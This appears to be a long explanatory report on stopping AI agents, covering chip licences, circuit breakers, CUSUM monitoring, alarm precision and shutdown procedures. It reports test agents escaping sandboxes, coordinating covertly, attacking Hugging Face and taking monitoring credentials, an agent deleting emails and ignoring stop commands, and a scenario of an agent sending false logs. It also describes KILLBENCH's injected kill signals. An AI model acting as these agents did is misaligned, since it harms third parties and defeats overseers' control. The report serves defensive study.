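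Suppose any three of five key holders can approve a renewal. A thief then has to compromise three of them, and the system can keep running if any two are lost. The holders can stop the system by withholding approval, but three of them must refuse. If all five must approve, any one of them can shut it down. Rival governments might insist on that kind of veto, but a company probably wouldn't want one manager's absence to cause a shutdown.

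People cannot approve a heartbeat every ten seconds. The holders could instead authorise the signing server for one day at a time and let it sign the individual heartbeats. A thief who stole the server's key could then use it for a day at most, provided the gates check the date.

### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the same idea to hardware. It proposes a security module on data-centre AI chips that would block a chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Either could refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence, for example. CNAS says that many of the necessary features already exist in commercial chips, but that most were not designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. It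 estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists tamper resistance as an open problem.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip instead of one module. Each block checks its own licence and controls a minor but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

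This protection makes the chip less reliable, because a fault in any one block can corrupt the chip's calculations. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of at least one block failing that year. Petrie's case is also based on analysis of possible attacks, not on tests of a manufactured chip.

The proposals differ widely in how long permission lasts. Petrie suggests licences valid for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or even deliver new licences on a storage device. Refusing to renew such a licence could work after a theft or during a long emergency, but it would be far too slow to stop a single misbehaving agent, since a three-day licence would have lasted about as long as the July intrusion.

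In Hall's article, Nitzberg proposes sending every chip a keep-alive message each minute, which is much faster. Taken literally, this would also cause constant false shutdowns. If the network randomly lost 1% of messages, 10,000 chips in a million-chip system would shut down every minute. With five independent attempts each minute, only about one chip a week would shut down this way, but any network outage longer than a minute would still stop them all.

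### Nvidia's objection

In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 AI chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a statement in which the regulator said that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied this in an August blog post.

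Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that nobody should build such features. Reber writes that a kill switch in every chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable hospital scanners or air-traffic systems. He compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government access undermined users' trust. Reber accepts optional software that the customer controls, but not a permanent hardware control operated by someone else.

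Supporters of chip licences reply that a licence is not a secret back door. Under CNAS's scheme, buyers would know about the requirement, there would be no hidden monitoring, and the rules would apply mainly to data-centre chips. In a primer published later that year, CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a hardware control that protects customers by letting only legitimate software run. These replies weaken the comparison with the Clipper Chip, because that chip let the government read private messages, whereas a licensing authority would only grant or withhold permission to compute.

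Petrie's many blocks make a chip harder to unlock, but they don't fully address the worry about a single point of failure, because they offer no protection if the authority loses its keys or an attacker blocks renewals. Shared keys, backups and longer licences reduce that risk, but longer licences also delay a shutdown.

Nvidia builds hardware that can stop an AI agent. Blycha and colleagues describe Nvidia's Sentry design, which monitors agents from separate hardware and, according to Nvidia, can quarantine one within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. This is consistent with Reber's post if the customer controls Sentry. The disagreement is mostly about whether an outside authority should control the shutdown mechanism.

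### The Chip Security Act

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, described plans for a bill that would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, focused on tracking instead. An early version would also have directed the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Like Nvidia, the centre warned that mandatory mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses.

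*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is narrower. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a reliable way to check whether exported AI chips had been illegally diverted. Exporters might use inspections, sworn inventories or "pings", in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server.

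In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

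CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The June wording is weaker: nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This removes any duty to require a kill switch but does not clearly prohibit one. The section also exempts chips inside the United States.

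On December 9, 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Under the June text, a chip would keep running even if a check could not confirm that it was where it should be, though the exporter might have to notify the Commerce Department.

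## Shutdown after repeated failures or suspicious behaviour

An agent with a valid lease can still get stuck, waste money or do harm, so the shutdown controller also needs triggers based on what the agent does. Some are simple counts, such as five errors in a row. Others fire when a monitor flags the agent's behaviour as suspicious. Some of these alarms will be false, and the more often they are, the less the controller can safely do without a person's approval.

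### Counting steps, money and failures

The simplest trigger is a cap on the number of steps. The baseline agent in Hemingway's experiments, which is faulty by design, never ends its own run and calls a simulated paid tool five times a second. A cap of 50 steps stops it in about ten seconds. A spending cap stops an agent that takes few but expensive steps. Both caps work even on faults that nobody foresaw or understands. But they also stop an agent that is making good progress on a long job, so the controller should warn the operator before the agent reaches the cap.

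Retries need their own count because they multiply. If the software behind a tool tries each failing request three times, the harness calls the failing tool three times, and the model reads the error and starts again until it has made three attempts in all, one request becomes 27. The controller should count requests at the gate between the agent and its tools, where all 27 pass, and not rely on the agent's own report of the failure.

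Repeated failure can also come before worse behaviour. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking, had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. A cap on failed attempts would probably have ended many of the runs that used the board, though it would not have detected the board itself.

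### The software circuit breaker

A household circuit breaker cuts the current when a circuit is overloaded. Software engineers use the same name for a small program that sits between an application and a service it depends on. While the breaker is closed, requests pass through and the breaker counts the failures. After too many failures, it opens and rejects every request immediately, without passing it on. After a wait of perhaps a minute, it becomes half-open and lets a trial request through. The breaker closes again if the trial succeeds and reopens for another wait if it fails.

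The terms "open" and "closed" come from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. A closed breaker therefore lets the agent work, but a safety mechanism that "fails closed" stops it.

Suppose the mail server goes down while the agent that chases unpaid invoices is working. Without a breaker, the agent may send thousands of retries, which can slow the server's recovery, or look for another way to send its emails. A breaker immediately refuses the agent's requests, so it can work on something else until the server recovers.

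The automatic restart makes sense here because the fault is in the mail server, and a trial request can show that the server is working again. That test can't show whether an agent has stopped looking for passwords, so a breaker that trips because of the agent's own behaviour should stay tripped until a person resets it.

A breaker that counts consecutive failures can be slow to trip, because every success resets the count to zero. If an agent makes 20 calls a minute and its error rate rises from 1% to 20%, with errors occurring at random, it will take about 3,900 calls, or more than three hours, to produce five failures in a row. A breaker that trips on ten failures within five minutes would trip after about 50 calls, or two and a half minutes. At the normal error rate, the chance of ten failures in any given five minutes is less than one in ten million.

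The consecutive count is faster when a service fails completely, since five failed calls take 15 seconds and ten take 30. It also works for an agent that makes one call an hour, whose failures would never fall within the same five minutes. A controller can run both counts and trip when either reaches its limit.

### Adding up weak evidence

Counting failures misses anything short of an outright failure. Suppose a monitor gives each of an agent's actions a suspicion score from 0 to 10. An agent that slowly drifts from its job may never score above 6, so a limit of 8 on single scores would not catch it.

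The standard remedy is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on memory in AI agents, traces to work by Page in 1954. After each action, the controller updates a running total:

new total = old total + score − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. The allowance is a little higher than the normal average score, so ordinary actions pull the total back toward zero. Because the total can't go below zero, a long record of good behaviour doesn't offset later misbehaviour.

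Here is a short run with a normal average of 2, an allowance of 3 and a threshold of 8:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Score minus 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The alarm sounds at the tenth action. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, normal behaviour would set off this alarm about once in 6,500 actions. Behaviour with an average score of 4 would set it off after about nine actions. A limit on single scores with equally rare false alarms would take nearly 90 actions to catch the same behaviour.

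*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents. The score at each step is the gap between what the agent does and what a model of healthy runs predicts. When an agent drifts slowly, each gap is small, so a test that looks only at recent steps never triggers, but CUSUM adds the gaps up. The method sets its threshold from healthy runs alone, which is practical because most companies have many healthy runs to learn from and few disasters.

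*SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules over several messages. Its allowance is the average score of harmless conversations, which may be adequate for a short conversation. But if the allowance in the example above were set to the normal average of 2, the total would not tend to fall during normal behaviour, and a false alarm would come about every 40 actions. *SafeDream* also has a grey zone just below the threshold, where the system runs a further analysis before it raises the alarm. A shutdown controller could use such a zone to begin closer monitoring.

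A company with enough examples of good and bad behaviour can replace the scores with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is more exact. With logarithms to base 2, an action that is four times as common in bad sessions as in good ones adds 2 to the total, and one half as common subtracts 1. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this version to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. A lower threshold detects the change sooner but gives more false alarms.

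Checking actions one at a time also makes false alarms more likely in long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a test that a monitor can repeat after every step of an agent's work, with an error level the user chooses in advance. No such test can distinguish good runs from bad ones if both produce the same scores.

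OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and ten of them are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It therefore catches nine bad sessions but also flags about 1,000 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real.

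The company then runs a second, independent check on the flagged sessions only. This check also catches 90% of the bad sessions, and it wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. A third check with the same accuracy would nearly eliminate false alarms:

| | Bad sessions still flagged | Good sessions still flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After two checks | About 8 | 10 | 45% |
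| After three checks | About 7 | 0.1 | 99% |

Statisticians call the last column precision. The first monitor's precision is low because good sessions outnumber bad ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the first monitor's alarms would occupy 21 people working eight-hour shifts, who would soon stop reading them carefully. After the second check, one person could review the day's alarms in three hours. But each check also misses some bad sessions, and the three together miss 27%.

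The second check is this effective only if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. *Many Steps into One* cites research showing that language models' errors are correlated. If the second check also flagged 30% of the first monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, about 300 would remain, and precision would be under 3%.

Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks that it had designed for the test. Scribner reports that the monitor caught eight of them in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. If each run had an independent one-in-two chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in a thousand would escape all ten. Running the same monitor again is therefore a poor second check. A better one would use different evidence, such as network records instead of the agent's written reasoning.

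OpenAI now uses several checks in sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These investigators are more capable but use more computing power, and they examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by late October the system had four automated layers followed by a human response. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Running the most computationally demanding investigator on every session would presumably take far more.

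### What to automate at each level of precision

In the earlier cost example, throttling for $1,000 was the best choice when an alarm had a 2% to 48% chance of being real, and a full stop for $25,000 was best above that. At those prices the first monitor's alarm justifies neither, two checks justify throttling, and three justify a full stop. More generally:

| Chance that an alarm is real | What the controller can do without asking |
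|---|---|
| About 1% | Keep fuller records, run the next check, and briefly hold back any action that the agent can't undo |
| About 45% | Throttle, restrict or briefly pause that one session, and alert a person |
| Above 95% | Isolate the agent and cancel its credentials, or terminate it |

These limits depend on how severe the possible harm is. If each bad session cost $10 million instead of $100,000, a full stop would be worthwhile whenever the alarm was at least 0.5% likely to be real, so the first monitor's alarm would be enough to justify one. The company would spend about $25 million a day, nearly all of it on stopping good sessions, to prevent $90 million in harm. It could avoid most of that expense by pausing each flagged session only while the second check runs.

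A company can also choose triggers that almost never fire by mistake, even if they miss most bad behaviour. One example is a tripwire, such as a decoy password that no legitimate job requires. Suppose a tripwire catches three of the ten bad sessions and wrongly flags one good session in ten million. About 97% of its alarms would be real, so the controller could isolate the agent immediately. OpenAI's technical report lists such tripwires among the detection methods the company is adding.

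### Early alarms in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several warnings before the alert that led it to stop its agents in July 2026. The agents got out through flaws in software that their isolated test machines shared. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part between July 7 and 13. The main events, with times in UTC from OpenAI's technical report, were:

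| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared software store, which went down | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| July 11, 16:07 | Ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nothing |
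| July 19, 12:03 | Made unusual requests with accounts in OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and investigated |
| July 19, 17:37 | Were still running | Began stopping the tests |

The alert came nearly eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, too late to shorten that attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that most of the agents had stopped at once on July 12, for reasons nobody knows, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The agents that set off the alert belonged to a separate test run. They had taken no part in the attack but had found keys that the earlier agents left behind.

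The earlier warnings failed for different reasons. On June 27, the monitoring worked. Staff traced the scan to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The alert may not have seemed serious because network scans are normal in a hacking test. But agents in separate sandboxes had no legitimate reason to exchange messages, so the message board was much stronger evidence of a problem than the scan.

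On July 5 OpenAI made a partial stop. It took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. But the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had repaired the damage without establishing why the agents had caused it. A rule that the cause must be recorded before a restart might have kept the tests paused.

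A simple limit on how much each agent could write to the software store could also have helped, and enforcing it would not have required judging what the agents' messages meant. The store was meant to supply agents with packages, but they had been writing their own files to it since April 20. By the end, according to 80,000 Hours, they had produced more than 70,000 messages and files.

The evidence in July was also strong enough that a monitor wouldn't have needed to combine several signs. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised it was attacking another company with a leaked token: "This is arguably unauthorized." A monitor reading that reasoning could have raised an alarm immediately, but OpenAI wasn't running a monitor on these tests.

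Even after the July 19 alert, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents took full control of one of the company's servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If responders wait, agents may be able to interfere with monitoring, which is a strong reason to pause them first and investigate afterwards.

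### The 30-minute rule

On June 27, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has since made pausing the default. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show in time that the alarm is false.

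OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the activity, so up to an hour could pass before the pause. The agents sometimes worked to shorter deadlines. One stopped because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, about nine days before the July 19 alert. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack and improving its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The monitors might do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

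The new rule might not have changed the outcome on June 27. The alert that day was accurate, but staff could have cleared it as a false alarm because the scan came from an authorised test. The rule works only if a "false" alarm means that the agents did not cross the boundary, whatever the test was for. In its technical report, OpenAI promises a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. This would leave less to the judgement of on-call staff.

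### Toward automatic shutdown

OpenAI's stated goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In August it was working towards this with a system that would terminate a test unless the people it paged responded within a short time.

By November OpenAI had also built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including training and tests. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also fails closed, stopping the models' output if Control Room goes down. Since responders may take 30 minutes to decide, automating the decision would now save far more time than speeding up the stop.

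A narrower stop should also make that decision easier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 the company temporarily shut down the whole service that ran its training sandboxes. OpenAI restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for one major kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted. A controller that caused such a shutdown on a false alarm would disrupt a lot of work unnecessarily, whereas Control Room can pause a single job.

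Some of the computing power freed by a stop can also be used for other work. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class for the affected kind of training fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved other work onto the idle chips and offset about 85% of the decline. If a mistaken pause in an internal test mostly delays work and frees chips for other uses, automatic pauses are justified there even when many alarms are false. Stopping a customer's agent halfway through a payment could do more damage, so it would require stronger evidence.

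## What a stop acts on, from one session to a data centre

OpenAI's Control Room can pause a single job because OpenAI runs both the model and the machines the job uses. Most companies with agents control only part of that system. Feldgoise and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describe a stop by its intervention level (the part of the system it acts on), its intervention owner (who has the technical control to carry it out) and its intervention action (what the owner does). The owner may be neither the AI's developer nor the company using it. Actions at the same level can also differ greatly in scope. A network owner can block one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, or cut the links between many machines. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

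### Seven levels

The table applies this scheme to the agent that chases unpaid invoices, assuming it uses a commercial model in a shared data centre. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from the moment the owner decides to act.

| Level | Who controls it | How fast | What keeps running | Whom else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | The person using the agent | Seconds | The agent's other sessions and any jobs it has handed on | Nobody |
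| Agent process | The company running the harness | Seconds | Sub-agents on other machines, queued jobs | Everyone using that agent |
| Credentials and tools | The company, and the services that accept the credentials | Seconds to minutes | The agent's reasoning, and any access nobody knows about | Other programs that share the credentials |
| Inference service | The model's developer or a cloud provider | Under a minute, if prepared | Ordinary programs the agent has started, copies of the model elsewhere | Every customer, unless the provider blocks only one account |
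| Network | The company for its own machines, internet providers beyond them | Seconds inside the company, hours or days across many providers | Everything on the disconnected machines | Everyone sharing the connection |
| Chip | The data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | The same job, if software moves it to another chip | Other customers' work on that chip |
| Building's power | The data-centre operator or the electricity company | Minutes, or however long the backup power lasts | Copies in other buildings | Every customer in the building |

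A single incident may need stops at several levels. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a finance agent that routes transactions wrongly. The company disables the agent and also blocks its access to other software until staff have restored the last configuration known to work.

Stopping the whole inference service affects people who have nothing to do with the incident. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that such a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. The provider can avoid most of this disruption by refusing requests from only the agent's account, but it has to know which account that is.

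At the chip level, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as controls that a data centre could install. Large models run across many chips, so slowing the connections would make a large model hard to run even while every chip stays on. Disconnecting one chip may achieve little, because the software that manages a data centre often treats the loss as a fault and restarts the job on another chip.

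Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not shut it down. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The electricity company therefore can't be sure of stopping an AI system unless someone inside the building also turns off the generators. Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last on their ladder of responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

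Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop should ask where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The invoice agent's operator can keep the answers on a card at their desk, but if an agent has escaped without its company noticing, even finding where the incident originates may take days.

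### A typed "stop" and an out-of-band stop

The most natural way to stop an agent is to type a stop command into the conversation. The model receives the command as just more text, so it works if the harness delivers it in time and the model then follows it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to a larger inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue repeatedly sent stop commands from a phone, but they failed, and Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records that remote attempts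 failed and Yue had to intervene physically.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost the original instruction during context compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, which can omit details. The larger inbox would have made this more likely. Compaction explains why the agent began deleting without approval, but not why the later commands failed. Some harnesses hold new messages until the agent finishes its current series of actions, and a model can also read a command and carry on. The coverage relies on Yue's own posts, which don't establish which of these happened.

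Going to the computer was an out-of-band stop, because it acted on the process and didn't need the model's cooperation. If the agent was using a token to open the mailbox, cancelling the token in the mail account's settings would have been another out-of-band stop, and Yue could have done that from the phone. A company can also build a stop button that halts the harness directly. Users can't tell by looking whether a button does this or only types "stop" for them, so the company should test it on an agent that has instructions to ignore messages.

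MuleSoft presents its Agent Kill Switch as an out-of-band stop. The operator can choose how much to halt and whether to use a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts off traffic to the agent at once. The order can come from a console, a chat program such as Slack, or another piece of software. MuleSoft says the switch also revokes the agent's tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on, so that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Each use adds an entry to a hash-chained log, in which every entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so operators can detect later changes to any entry. In another post, MuleSoft adds that when an agent hands a task to another agent, the first agent's identity stays attached to the task, which should help an operator find everything that needs to stop.

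These are MuleSoft's claims about its own product. The switch can revoke only credentials it has on record, not a password the agent finds while working. MuleSoft also advertises a "Restore" command that returns an agent to its exact state before the stop with "no manual data repairs required". The command may do this for the agent, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. It also restores whatever led the agent to misbehave, so a company should require the cause to be recorded before anyone uses the command.

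### What keeps going after the model stops

Suppose the company ends the invoice agent's main process and does nothing else. The mail server still sends forty reminders already queued for that afternoon, because it needs nothing more from the agent. Two sub-agents on other machines keep working through their parts of the list. The next morning, a scheduled task starts a new copy of the agent with the same faulty export. A new copy could even start within seconds, since many companies run software that restarts any program that ends unexpectedly, and that software can't distinguish an emergency stop from a crash unless someone has configured it to.

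Stopping the inference service would halt the main agent and both sub-agents, since none can choose its next action without the model. The mail server and the scheduled task would keep running because they are ordinary software. If an agent has written a program that copies files every hour, the copying continues after the agent stops.

Messages already sent are harder still to undo. A debtor who received three reminders may pay three times, and another company's agent may read a reminder and act on it. The sender can apologise and refund the money but cannot control the recipient's systems.

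Copies and stolen credentials can lead to a second incident after the first has ended. For example, the agents behind OpenAI's July 19 alert found keys left over from the attack on Hugging Face. Replacing the keys would have prevented this, but ending every process from the first run would not have.

Responders can deal with what an agent leaves behind after a stop much faster if the harness records each job, sub-agent, schedule and outgoing message when the agent creates it. The record should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Without this record, responders have to reconstruct the agent's work from the logs of every service it could reach.

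### The order of a full stop

A full stop should contain the agent before ending it:

1. Close the gate between the agent and its tools, and cut its machines off from the network. Leave a separate connection open for responders and logs.
2. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, along with any others they could have read.
3. Freeze queues, scheduled tasks and automatic restarts.
4. Pause the main agent, then its sub-agents, and save a copy of their memory as evidence.
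5. End the processes.
6. Search other machines and accounts for leftovers, and warn anyone who received a harmful message.
7. Check from outside that everything has stopped, using network records and the model provider's usage logs.

Closing the gate comes first because it blocks further harm within seconds and is easy to reverse if the alarm is false. Revoking credentials comes next because the network cut covers only known machines, and a copy elsewhere could still use a stolen key. The third step has to come before the fifth, or ending a process may cause it to restart. The main agent should stop before its sub-agents because it might replace any that stop first.

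The fifth step destroys evidence, but an operator in a hurry is likely to start with it because it feels the most decisive. The agent's memory may hold the only list of what the agent started, and losing that memory does not disable the agent's credentials or stop its queued emails from going out.

A program can carry out the first four steps almost at once, and it should do so if the agent may resist, so that the agent gets no warning. The order still matters, because some steps will finish late or fail. The final check should last longer than the interval between scheduled tasks. If the company watches for only a day, it could miss a task that runs every Monday.

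### Systems that somebody else runs

All of this requires the company to have access to the gate, the credentials and the machines. Often the organisation that needs the stop has access to none of them. ControlAI warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's AI might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which nobody has full control. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The model's developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gave the developer no control over the modified agent or the hardware. Nobody can revoke all the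 agent's credentials, because it has created new ones and no complete list exists.

The data-centre operator can still turn off the machines. If the operator refuses or is unreachable, the authorities could try to cut the building's internet connections, but they would have to reach every company that provides one, and missing a single connection would leave the agent a way out. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent, because a capable agent could deliberately cause several of them, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order the stop. It is therefore a mistake to multiply the small chances of each failure and conclude that all of them together are very unlikely.

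Governments must also work out whose system it is. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on how to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a key need because it would shape the response abroad.

A victim can defend its own systems without controlling the computers an agent runs on. Hugging Face did this in July, when it ended an intrusion on its servers by locking the agents out. But an agent that is locked out can still attack others. A more ambitious approach is for the victim to try to stop the agent itself by putting a signal where the agent will read it.

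### KILLBENCH: halting an agent through a web page

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested this idea with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. The benchmark gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of task, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for security flaws. The requests used ten known ways of getting round a model's safety training. The second web page each agent opened contained text meant to make the agent stop.

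The team compared four such texts. The first was a direct command, written to look like an instruction to the model. The second was a legal notice citing real computer-crime laws. The third was a string of characters, generated by an optimisation program, that was meant to trigger a refusal. The last, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude by itself that its task was illegitimate.

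Without any signal, agents based on GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 60.5% for Qwen3.6, 92.7% for Grok-4.3 and 99.5% for Gemma4. In the remaining cases, the model itself refused. To separate these refusals from the effect of the signal, the main measure excludes agents that refused before reaching it. It counts how many of the others stopped as soon as they saw the signal's text, before doing anything harmful.

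On this measure, AutoGuard halted 98.11% of agents using Grok-4.3 in a version that could also see images, and 82.76% of text-only agents using GPT-5.2. These are among the best results. Averaged over all the combinations of model and agent, AutoGuard stopped fewer than half:

| Signal | Malicious agents halted, average | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
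| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The last column shows how the same signals affected 250 legitimate tasks. The direct command stopped nearly all of them, so a shop that put it on every page would also block customers' shopping agents. AutoGuard stopped fewer, but still most of them. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads.

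Attackers can also weaken these signals by instructing their agents to ignore them. Such instructions cut the direct command's average success rate from 62.9% to 7.7%, and AutoGuard's from 56.8% to 16.4%. On an openly available model with its safety training removed, AutoGuard still halted 39.47% of agents, but the legal notice halted only 0.16%. The notice seems to work only on models trained to respect the law.

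Success rates outside the experiment would probably be lower, because the experiment ensured that every agent that reached the second page received the signal. An agent on the open internet might never visit that page, or its software might strip out the text. If half of all agents read the signal and 47% of those obeyed, the signal would stop fewer than a quarter. The team ran each test once, covered only web browsing and didn't measure whether the harm occurred.

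A kill signal in a web page, like Yue's typed commands, depends on the model obeying it. It also relies on a flaw that developers are trying to fix, which is that models can follow instructions hidden in web pages. Criminals use this flaw to hijack people's agents, an attack known as indirect prompt injection, and a model that resists their instructions may also resist a kill signal. Lee and colleagues call their signals a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do. Such a channel would help with agents whose makers honour it, but the maker of a malicious agent could leave out support for it.

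### RAND's global options

No single owner could stop an AI system that had spread across the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against such a system if the threat were imminent and catastrophic.

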